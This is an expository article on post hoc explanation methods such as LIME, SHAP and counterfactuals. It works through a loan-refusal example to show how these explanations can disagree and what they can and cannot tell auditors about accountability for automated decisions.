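# Post hoc explanation and organisational accountability in the auditing of automated decisions

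## What makes an automated decision opaque, and what is a post hoc explanation?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to award benefits, and online platforms to open or close access to work. Many use a statistical model fitted to records of past cases, and the organisation using the model often cannot explain in usable terms why it produced a particular result. A common remedy is a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the decision that someone produces afterwards, with a separate method or from the system itself, without simplifying the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that explain single decisions in this way as currently the most prominent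 way to obtain an explanation.

Many people hope that post hoc explanations will help to hold organisations to account. Accountability here means that an organisation must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An algorithmic audit, a systematic evaluation of a system or of the organisation running it against stated criteria, can supply that forum with evidence. How much a post hoc explanation adds to this evidence depends on what it contains, and therefore on the method used to compute it.

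### The parties to a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and the bank's software turns her down. She is the decision subject. The company that built the scoring model is its provider, and the bank, which uses the model to decide, is the deployer. She asks why, and the bank runs an explanation method and sends her the output. If she doubts the answer, an auditor may examine the model or the bank's handling of it, and a regulator with legal powers over the bank may demand records or impose a penalty. (Whether the law entitles her to an explanation at all is a separate question.)

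Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, use a similar set of parties but combine provider and deployer into a single "creator", reasoning that a developer builds for its user and that the two usually want the same thing. This simplification is fair for their purpose, but it hides a common situation in which the bank has bought a model it cannot inspect and understands it nearly as little as the applicant does. In either case, as they also observe, the party that supplies the explanation is typically the party whose decision is in dispute, and its interests conflict with those of the person who asked.

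The model in this example is very simple. The lender approves anyone who has a high income *or* has lived at one address for a long time. The applicant meets neither condition.

### Three sources of opacity

A decision is opaque when people with reason to know how it was made cannot find out. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) sets out three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is lack of expertise, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third is complexity, since a model optimised over a great many dimensions at once does not match the scale or style of human reasoning.

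These can occur separately. Anyone could understand the rule "high income or long residence", but an applicant cannot learn it if the provider keeps it as a trade secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost argues that a reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool's reasoning if given access, so the barrier is legal and forced disclosure would remove it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for any human to understand and functions whose owners will not disclose them.

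Explanation methods do nothing about secrecy. Someone with access to the model has to run the method, and Bordt and colleagues list as one of the practical attractions of these methods that the deployer does not have to disclose the model. A bank could attach an explanation to every refusal and still keep its model confidential. Besold and Uckelman therefore assign explanation methods to the other two sources of opacity, lack of expertise and complexity. They add that secrecy can be hard to resolve, and that in some cases resolving it may not even be desirable.

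This view is slightly generous even for those two sources. Besold and Uckelman concede that the simplified versions of a model which some methods extract often still look technical and require considerable expertise. The method also leaves the model as complex as before and describes it only partially. The view also leaves out part of the problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a prediction from the opacity of learning, which is the difficulty of understanding how training produced the model. The methods described below take the finished model as given, so they do not explain to the applicant how the lender came to have a model that counts short tenancies against people.

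### Interpretable models, and explanations added afterwards

One response to complexity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Rudin describes such models as constrained in form, and denies that any single definition could fit every field. For tables of meaningful quantities, a useful constraint is often sparsity, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The lender's two-part rule easily meets this constraint, as does a short decision tree, where an applicant can trace the branches that led to her refusal. Such models need no separate explanation, because people can see from the model itself how it reached a decision.

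The other response is to keep the complicated model and add an explanation of it. Rudin describes this explanation as a second model meant to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. Rudin argues that it cannot reproduce all of it, because a perfect copy simple enough to understand would make the original unnecessary. This gap limits the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes. Rudin's description fits some methods better than others. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that a counterfactual explanation reports the model's own output for a slightly different input, whereas LIME and SHAP add a layer of estimation on top of the model.

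The boundary between the two responses is not sharp. The same chapter gives the example of boosted trees, a method that adds together many decision trees and that few people would call interpretable. If each tree has only one split, the sum becomes something like an additive model, from which one can read off each input's contribution.

Independently of this distinction, an account of a model can be a local explanation of one decision or a global description of the model's behaviour across a whole population. For a global description, an analyst might shuffle the income values among all past applicants, run the model again and record how much its error grows. The result could show that income matters a great deal on average without showing whether it affected a particular applicant's refusal. Likewise, income's role in one refusal does not establish how much it matters on average. Besold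 and Uckelman note that an organisation can normally explain only the general mechanism before a decision, but can explain both the mechanism and the individual case afterwards. Applicants mostly want local explanations, while an auditor looking for a pattern needs a global description or a great many local explanations combined.

### LIME: a straight line near one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME uses the fact that a function with a complicated overall shape may look nearly straight close to one point. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's outputs, not its internal workings. The method has four steps.

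1. Describe the case as a list of simple components that are either present or absent, such as the words in a text.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing components at random, and run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls off quickly with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results. Those coefficients are the explanation.

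In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting around the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ under that weighting, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each input a number for its share in the output. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. In one explanation, the heavily weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, which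 could not be detected from the accuracy figure.

In the loan rule, approval is scored as 1 and refusal as 0. Each of the applicant's two traits can stay as it is or flip, which gives four variants, and the lender refuses only the one in which both traits stay. If all four carry equal weight, the best-fitting linear model assigns coefficients of −0.5 to low income and −0.5 to short residence, and it scores the applicant's own case at 0.25 when the true output is 0. The analyst can also choose to make the weights fall with distance from the applicant's case. If they fall so fast that the most distant variant, with both traits flipped, counts for almost nothing, the coefficients move towards −1 each and the model fits the other three variants almost exactly.

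### SHAP: dividing the gap from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected to LIME's weighting, which had been chosen by rule of thumb. With that choice, LIME's numbers need not add up to the model's actual output. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a reference population, the set of cases she is compared against.

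In words, the calculation runs like this. Choose some group of inputs, hold them at the applicant's values, let all the other inputs vary as they do in the reference population, and average the model's output. Then add one more input to the group, hold that at the applicant's value too, and note how far the average moves. The SHAP value of an input is the size of that movement averaged over every order in which one could add the inputs. In symbols, with $d$ inputs and $v(J)$ for the average output when the inputs in group $J$ are held fixed:

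$$\phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $J$ come before input $j$. Lundberg and Lee defined $v$ with a conditional expectation, so the remaining inputs vary as they do among people who match the applicant on the fixed inputs. Much current practice ignores the dependence between the fixed and remaining inputs, and Günther and colleagues analyse this simpler version. The two versions give the same result when the inputs are independent.

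Suppose that in the lender's reference population half the people have a high income, half have lived at the same address for a long time, and the two traits are independent. The four combinations are then equally common, and the lender approves three of them.

| Inputs held at the applicant's values | Average approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Low income | 0.50 |
| Short residence | 0.50 |
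| Both | 0 |

If income is added first, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.50, a change of −0.25. Adding residence then lowers it to 0, a change of −0.50. If residence is added first, residence gets −0.25 and income gets −0.50. Each trait's Shapley value is the mean of its two changes, −0.375. The two values sum to −0.75, the difference between the applicant's refusal (0) and the average approval rate (0.75). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that also meet two other conditions: an absent input gets no credit, and an input's value does not fall if the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before.

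The arithmetic is correct but easy to misread. Either change alone would reverse the refusal: raising the applicant's income, for example, would change the output from 0 to 1. Yet the two values of −0.375 could suggest that each trait accounts for half of the refusal, so that she would have to improve both. If a stricter lender approved only people with *both* traits, the same calculation would give her −0.125 for each, and neither change alone would help. Both rules therefore produce equal negative values, but the practical advice is the opposite. The figures also depend on the reference population, and a different one could change them even if the rule and the applicant stayed the same.

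The computation needed to calculate Shapley values exactly grows quickly, because the number of groups doubles with each input and passes a billion at thirty inputs. Lundberg and Lee's best-known shortcut, Kernel SHAP, combines the two methods. They found the one weighting of variants that makes a regression like LIME's return Shapley values, so an analyst can estimate those values from a sample of variants.

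### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, considered what a person could do with an explanation and concluded that it need not describe the inside of the model. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that they would have been offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

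To find such a statement, a program holds the model fixed and searches over inputs. It looks for a point $x'$ that yields the desired output $y'$ and lies as close as possible to the real person $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a wrong output, and the program raises the multiplier $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. The second term, $d$, measures how far the imagined person is from the actual one. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which people can understand.

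The choice of distance affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. A plain squared distance produced nonsensical results, including a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. The scaled distance left the grade averages unchanged and altered the exam scores instead. For the two Black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

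The search has two answers for the refused applicant: "with a high income you would have received the loan" and "with a long residence you would have received the loan". Both are true, and they tie if the distance treats the two traits alike. Unlike the pair of −0.375s, each identifies a change that would have worked. But if the bank sends only the first, she will not learn of the second, and the difference matters because a person can sometimes find better-paid work in months but has to wait to reach ten years at an address. Wachter and colleagues recommend supplying several varied counterfactuals for this sort of reason. Their method also has no causal model and changes each input as though it were independent of the others, so the explanation cannot show that a better-paid job may require her to move house.

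### When equally good models disagree

All three methods explain the model the lender uses, but the lender may have had others to choose from. Suppose a second applicant has a low income but a long residence, and exactly half of the lender's past borrowers with that profile repaid. A model that approves anyone with a high income or a long residence will be wrong about half of these people. A model that considers only income will refuse them all and also be wrong about half. The two models agree on everyone else, so they are equally accurate, but the first approves this applicant and the second refuses.

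This is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models decide the same person's case differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines it formally, also including rival models whose accuracy is within a small chosen margin of the best model's, and proposes two measures. Ambiguity is the proportion of people whose outcome would change under at least one rival model. Discrepancy is the largest proportion whose outcomes would change if the organisation switched to a single rival. The paper illustrates the extreme with an artificial dataset of 100 cases and two yes-or-no traits, on which four simple rules each make 25 errors. One of the four is the lender's "either trait" rule. Switching from any of these rules to another changes 50 decisions, and no case gets the same answer from all four.

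The effect is less extreme in real data, but it remains. Using records of defendants scored by COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen. Marx and colleagues deliberately searched for disagreement, so their figures show how much defensible models can differ, not how much two of them usually do. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that similarly accurate models agreed substantially more often in its own prison data than in the theoretical worst case. It seems an organisation has to measure how severe the effect is in its own system.

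Models can also make the same predictions for different reasons, which the literature calls procedural multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

With predictive multiplicity, the result itself depends on which model the bank chooses, and an explanation of the chosen model does not cover the alternatives. If the second applicant's bank had used the income-only model, she would have correctly learned from a counterfactual explanation that a higher income would have secured the loan, but not that an equally accurate model would have approved her as she was. Marx and colleagues propose that lenders report such conflicts between models, partly so that an explanation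 does not make the deployed model look better justified than it is.

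## Why can one decision be given many different explanations?

Switching to another model can change both a decision and its explanation, but an organisation can also explain a single decision in many ways without changing its model. Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for settling disputes. If they are right, explanations are least dependable in disputes, when a court or regulator most needs them.

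### The argument from discretion

An explanation method can refer only to a model's behaviour and the limited set of recorded traits the model receives. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model trained on age and blood pressure but not on smoking. An explanation might then give age as the reason for a diagnosis when smoking caused the patient's illness.

Even within these limits, a complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason. An analyst can describe how steeply the output changes near the applicant, how far the output lies from the average, or which changes would reverse the decision. Each description can be accurate, and there is no mathematical basis for calling one of them *the* contribution of her income.

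A decision can have many explanations even when the rule behind it is simple. Under the lender's rule, either of the applicant's missing traits would have secured the loan, so there is no fact about which one was the main reason for the refusal. Someone who can read the rule does not need a main reason, but someone who receives only a ranking of reasons does not know that the ranking could have been different. Even so, not all explanations are equally good. A letter blaming the applicant's age would be false, because the rule does not use age.

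If a decision has no unique reason, whoever explains it must choose a method and its settings, such as LIME's weighting, the distance used in a counterfactual search or SHAP's reference population. An organisation that built its own model has also chosen the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out a bad method, such as one whose output does not respond to the model at all, but they see no objective reason to prefer any one of the many reasonable options that remain.

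The remaining premises concern the people involved. The person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing in a *cooperative context*, but have conflicting interests in an *adversarial context*. A bank that expects a refused applicant to use the explanation against it has an incentive to choose one she cannot contest. Yet people ask for explanations to trust a system, contest a decision or do better next time, and an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations fail in adversarial contexts even when the bank runs a standard method correctly. Providers can also deliberately give misleading explanations, but the argument does not depend on this.

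Debugging is a typical cooperative use of explanations, because the developer gains nothing from one that makes the model look better than it is. A developer who learns from LIME that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" can check the training messages. If one method turns up nothing useful, the developer tries another. Having many counterfactuals helps here, because each gives a further hint about the model.

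The same parties can have both shared and opposing interests. A bank and a refused applicant may both gain if she learns how to qualify next year, but their interests conflict if she suspects discrimination. The argument is strongest in the second case, which is also where an explanation would matter most to an auditor.

### What the demonstrations show

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model used 12 traits and was right in 87% of test cases. They explained its prediction for one person using four methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and a score derived from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while the counterfactual score attributed the largest share to capital gains.

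A defender of these methods could object that their outputs do not contradict each other because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point. A loan applicant who receives a list of main reasons cannot tell from it which of these things the bank measured.

Even a single method can produce many counterfactuals for the same decision. On the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants described by 20 traits, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also compared two models with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the more accurate model also worked for the other.

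In another demonstration, researchers used measurements of breast tumours to train one linear model on the real diagnoses and another on randomly assigned ones. The first was right in 96% of test cases and the second in 36%, but their SHAP outputs were hard to tell apart. The result shows that a plausible-looking explanation is no evidence that the model has learned anything. SHAP may still have described both models accurately, because even a model fitted to random labels computes an output from its inputs, and SHAP divides that output among them.

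For the attribution methods, Bordt and colleagues present charts for the first few people in each test set and do not calculate a rate of disagreement. The charts show that large differences occur, but not how common they are.

### The refused applicant in a different reference population

Changing the reference population alone can reverse which trait an explanation gives as the main reason for the loan refusal. When half the population had each trait, income and residence each received −0.375. Suppose instead that the bank compares the applicant with a population where 90% have a high income and 10% have a long residence, again independently. The lender refuses only people with neither trait, who make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of this population, so the average approval rate is 0.91.

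Holding income at the applicant's low value reduces the rate to 0.10, because only people with a long residence still qualify. Holding residence at her short value reduces it only to 0.90. With both held, the rate is 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.10-0.91)+(0-0.90)\bigr] = -0.855$$

$$\phi_{\text{residence}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.90-0.91)+(0-0.10)\bigr] = -0.055$$

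If the shares are swapped, the two values swap as well.

| Share with high income | Share with long residence | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.855 | −0.055 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.055 | −0.855 |

The applicant, the rule and the method are the same in every row. SHAP divides the difference between her score and the population's average score among her traits, and gives the larger share to whichever trait is unusual in that population. Her low income therefore gets the larger share when she is compared with high earners, and her short residence does when she is compared with people who rarely move.

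The bank might compare the refused applicant with applicants at a city branch, who earn well and move often, or with applicants in a rural district where most families have stayed for decades. Either choice could be defensible, and the arithmetic would be correct in both cases. With the first group, the bank could write that it refused her mainly because of her income, and with the second, mainly because of her short residence. If she suspects that the residence criterion works against recent immigrants, only the letter about residence gives her something to question.

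### How often methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts. Of the 25, 24 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One interviewee recalled a loan denial for which one explanation had bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another had it counting against.

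Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the *k* traits with the largest values in each explanation, and the other two compare the ordering of any chosen set of traits. The last column below shows the results for the two lopsided loan explanations, with *k* = 2.

| Measure | What it computes | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* traits that appear in both lists | 1 |
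| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orderings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of traits placed in the same order | 0 |

How much the two explanations agree depends heavily on the measure. They agree perfectly on which traits are relevant and on the direction of each one's effect, but disagree completely on which is more important. If the bank reports only one reason (*k* = 1), feature agreement also drops to 0.

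The researchers then applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven traits, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Random noise is an unlikely cause, since Krishna and colleagues increased the sample sizes until the results settled and computed the Shapley values for COMPAS exactly. The methods disagreed more on the German Credit data, and more still on a text classifier, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions almost alike, with a correlation of 0.90.

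*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something a developer can adjust while training a model. Two methods may therefore agree because someone trained the model to make them agree, so their agreement does not prove that their explanations are correct.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor basis for choosing when the aim is to find out whether a model works in some unexpected way. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and another 36% described no way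 of resolving the conflict. The study's headline figure, that 86% lacked a principled approach, combines these two groups and so represents 12 people. Still, these people were mostly trying to understand or debug models and had little reason to prefer a convenient answer. Even when people cooperate and have no motive to choose selectively, they still need a way to decide which explanation to rely on.

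A single method can also give different explanations for the same decision. SHAP usually works from a sample of the reference population. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it with samples of 100 records while keeping the model and the person fixed. For one German Credit applicant, the top three reasons in one run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

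This was an extreme case. For the same type of neural network, the trait that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of German Credit explanations. On a much larger credit dataset, however, the top-ranked trait differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, so an applicant could receive a different main reason because the bank ran the software again.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

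Counterfactual explanations avoid part of this difficulty, because each one states a fact about the model that someone with access to it can check. But the organisation still chooses which facts to pass on. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* with a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have qualified with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He does not tell her that she would also have qualified if she had identified as male, even though he claims to prefer explanations that change fewer traits.

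Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In one example, Bob gives Alice a true explanation for why she was refused a loan, and she gets the loan when she reapplies two years later, but she never learns that the refusal depended on her gender. Counterfactuals exposed the role of race in the law-school example, but they can expose this kind of dependence only if the provider discloses them.

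Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed that its only preference was for counterfactuals with few changes, but who in fact avoided those that altered sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who had the code and could rerun the stated procedure would have found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100.

When an auditor has less access, ordinary random variation can hide the provider's selection of explanations. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive traits changed fewer traits on average than the unrestricted runs, so a good score on the stated criterion does not rule out selection. An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting it. Reproducing an explanation shows that the stated procedure could have produced the result, but not that the provider never tried and discarded others.

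### Would fixed standards remove the discretion?

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that someone other than the bank should make these choices. Hinns and colleagues recommend that fields such as banking adopt shared standards for which explanation method to use, how to rank explanations and how to report them. If a regulator also required every lender to compare a refused applicant with all of its applicants from the previous year, she would have one correct pair of SHAP values, and an auditor could recompute it.

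Cryptography could let the applicant check compliance herself while the model stays confidential. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the bank first publishes a sealed commitment to its model. With each explanation, the bank then supplies a proof that it ran an agreed version of LIME correctly on that model. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that determine LIME's variants, so the bank cannot pick a convenient sample. In tests on neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The system would stop a bank from switching models or altering the calculation, but it cannot establish whether LIME was the right method or whether its settings suited the purpose.

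Existing credit rules indicate how much a standard would have to specify. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, but the official commentary on the regulation requires no single method for finding them, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The commentary's two examples are comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and comparing her with all applicants.

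In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo propose a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with a single approved profile. They consider several candidates for this profile, including a median and the nearest point at which the bank would approve, but do not settle on one. In the loan example, the explanation depends entirely on this choice. Income receives −1 and residence 0 if the approved person has a high income and a short residence, but income receives 0 and residence −1 if that person has a low income and a long residence.

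Even a rule that fixed the comparison group might leave room for choice. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared refused applicants with people who had only just passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The late payment contributed most to the gap in scores when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, but credit use contributed most when the tool compared the applicant only with those who had just passed and had more similar records. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley calculation does not determine which comparison to use.

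A standard would also have to address random sampling. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP became much more stable when they replaced random samples with a compressed summary of the reference population. But on the larger credit dataset, the top-three lists from the summary differed from those based on the full data by more than a randomised benchmark in 78–90% of comparisons. The summary is in effect a different reference population, so the more stable explanations describe a decision relative to that population instead of the original one.

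Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model conflict with one another, which makes it harder for a regulator to use them to choose the standard. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the model's support for a decision falls when the tester removes the traits named in the explanation. *Sufficiency* measures how much of that support remains when the tester keeps only those traits.

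Here, removing a trait means switching it to its opposite. Under the lender's rule, switching the applicant's income turns the refusal into an approval, so the explanation "low income" passes the comprehensiveness test. It fails the sufficiency test, because keeping her low income but switching her residence also produces an approval. For the stricter lender who demands both traits, the same explanation fails the comprehensiveness test and passes the sufficiency test.

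Shanklin and colleagues think the choice between explanations need not be arbitrary, because an explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it can settle what it should claim and which comparisons count. For instance, an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to learn of a trait that would alter the decision if it were different, whether or not that trait alone would have led to a refusal. However, when they examined the Wells Fargo procedure in this way, they found that the context of a credit refusal justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

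A detailed standard for explanations, set by someone outside the bank, would stop the bank from selecting an explanation case by case. It would not establish a single true reason for each decision, because the regulator would be making a choice that the bank used to make. The bank could also still choose its model, which can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a set of diabetes records. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values differed for a patient about whom they made the same prediction.

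Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to disregard the explanations. Checking whether an explanation matches a model requires permission to query the model, and an auditor with that permission can test the decisions directly. In the loan example, four queries, one for each combination of traits, reveal the entire rule, whichever reference population the bank prefers. A real model has far too many combinations to test them all, which weakens the advice. An auditor who can test only a fraction of the cases might still benefit from explanations that narrow down how the model behaves in the rest.

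## What can a post hoc explanation tell an auditor about the model?

An auditor who can test only some of a model's decisions has to infer the rest. How much an explanation helps with this depends on what the auditor already knows about the kind of model the bank uses.

Suppose the auditor knows that the lender's model is a yes-or-no rule on two traits, income and length of residence. The lender refuses an applicant with a low income and a short residence, which is consistent with eight of the 16 possible rules. If the lender adds the counterfactual that a high income would have secured the loan, four rules remain. If it instead reports a SHAP value of −0.375 for each trait, and the auditor knows that half the reference population has each trait independently, only one rule remains, because each of the eight produces a different pair of values. An auditor with this background knowledge can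 therefore identify the whole model from values that could mislead the applicant about what to change.

Real credit models use many more inputs, often with continuous values, and infinitely many models can fit any one decision. Counting the models that still fit no longer works, so we need a more general definition.

### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues start from a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ that represents what the recipient already knows, such as "the model is a decision tree". The decision on a person $x_0$ narrows this class to the models that give her the same output as the real model $f$. The explanation $\mathcal{E}$ narrows it further, to the models that would also have the same explanation:

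$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation can exclude a few models and still be uninformative. The test compares two lists of the patterns of outputs that other people, drawn at random, could receive. The first list covers the models that were possible before the explanation, and the second covers those still possible after it. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough draw, there is a positive probability that the second list is shorter than the first. Otherwise, every pattern that was possible before the explanation remains possible after it.

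Decision trees show why the definition refers to outputs. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes with each input at the applicant's values. A tree's output is constant between its splits, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient excludes only trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees can still produce any outputs for everyone else.

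The results also cover anchors. An anchor is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income below £20,000 and residence under three years", together with the rule's precision. Precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness | the steepness is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
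| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, when the precision is below 100% | the tree's depth is limited, or the precision is exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee of being nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or the steepness is limited and the bank also reports the score at the counterfactual |
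| Counterfactual guaranteed to be nearest | none of the classes studied | the model is in any of the classes above |

The negative proofs alter a model only where the sample would not reveal the change. For gradients, the proof starts with any model that fits the decision and any finite group of other people. It changes the model in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant so that the gradient at the applicant's data point matches the reported one, while the outputs for the others stay the same. The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so this works even if the model's steepness is limited. Limiting how fast the steepness changes prevents it, because the reported slope must then persist for some distance.

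SHAP draws on a much larger part of the data, but a similar construction works. Apart from the average output, the applicant's SHAP values depend only on outputs for people who share at least one input value with her, such as the same income. A tree of unlimited depth can enclose each person who shares no value with her in a box too small to contain anyone who does, and can then give the people in these boxes any outputs without changing her explanation. This holds even when the model adds up one contribution per input, a case in which SHAP recovers each of her contributions exactly, because the contribution of a £30,000 income does not determine that of a £31,000 income. A tree with at most $K$ successive splits has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so it cannot assign outputs this freely.

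An ordinary counterfactual shows an auditor the model's decision at one additional point. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, the auditor also learns that anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as she did. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs search by rules of thumb and do not provide this guarantee.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided that the rules do not overlap), because a sufficiently flexible model can be made to fit them all by changing an arbitrarily small part of its behaviour. Auditors who average SHAP values over thousands of applicants therefore still need another reason to think that the pattern extends to the next applicant.

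The positive results suggest that a bank could also disclose a cap on the depth of its decision trees or a limit on how steeply the score can change, or guarantee that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. The auditor would need grounds to believe such a statement, which a refusal letter cannot provide.

Under this definition, an explanation that rules nothing out is uninformative, even if it makes one kind of model far more likely. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to later work. The definition also counts an explanation as informative if it determines the model's behaviour only in a tiny region, even though an auditor may have no use for it.

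### Does a higher income raise the score?

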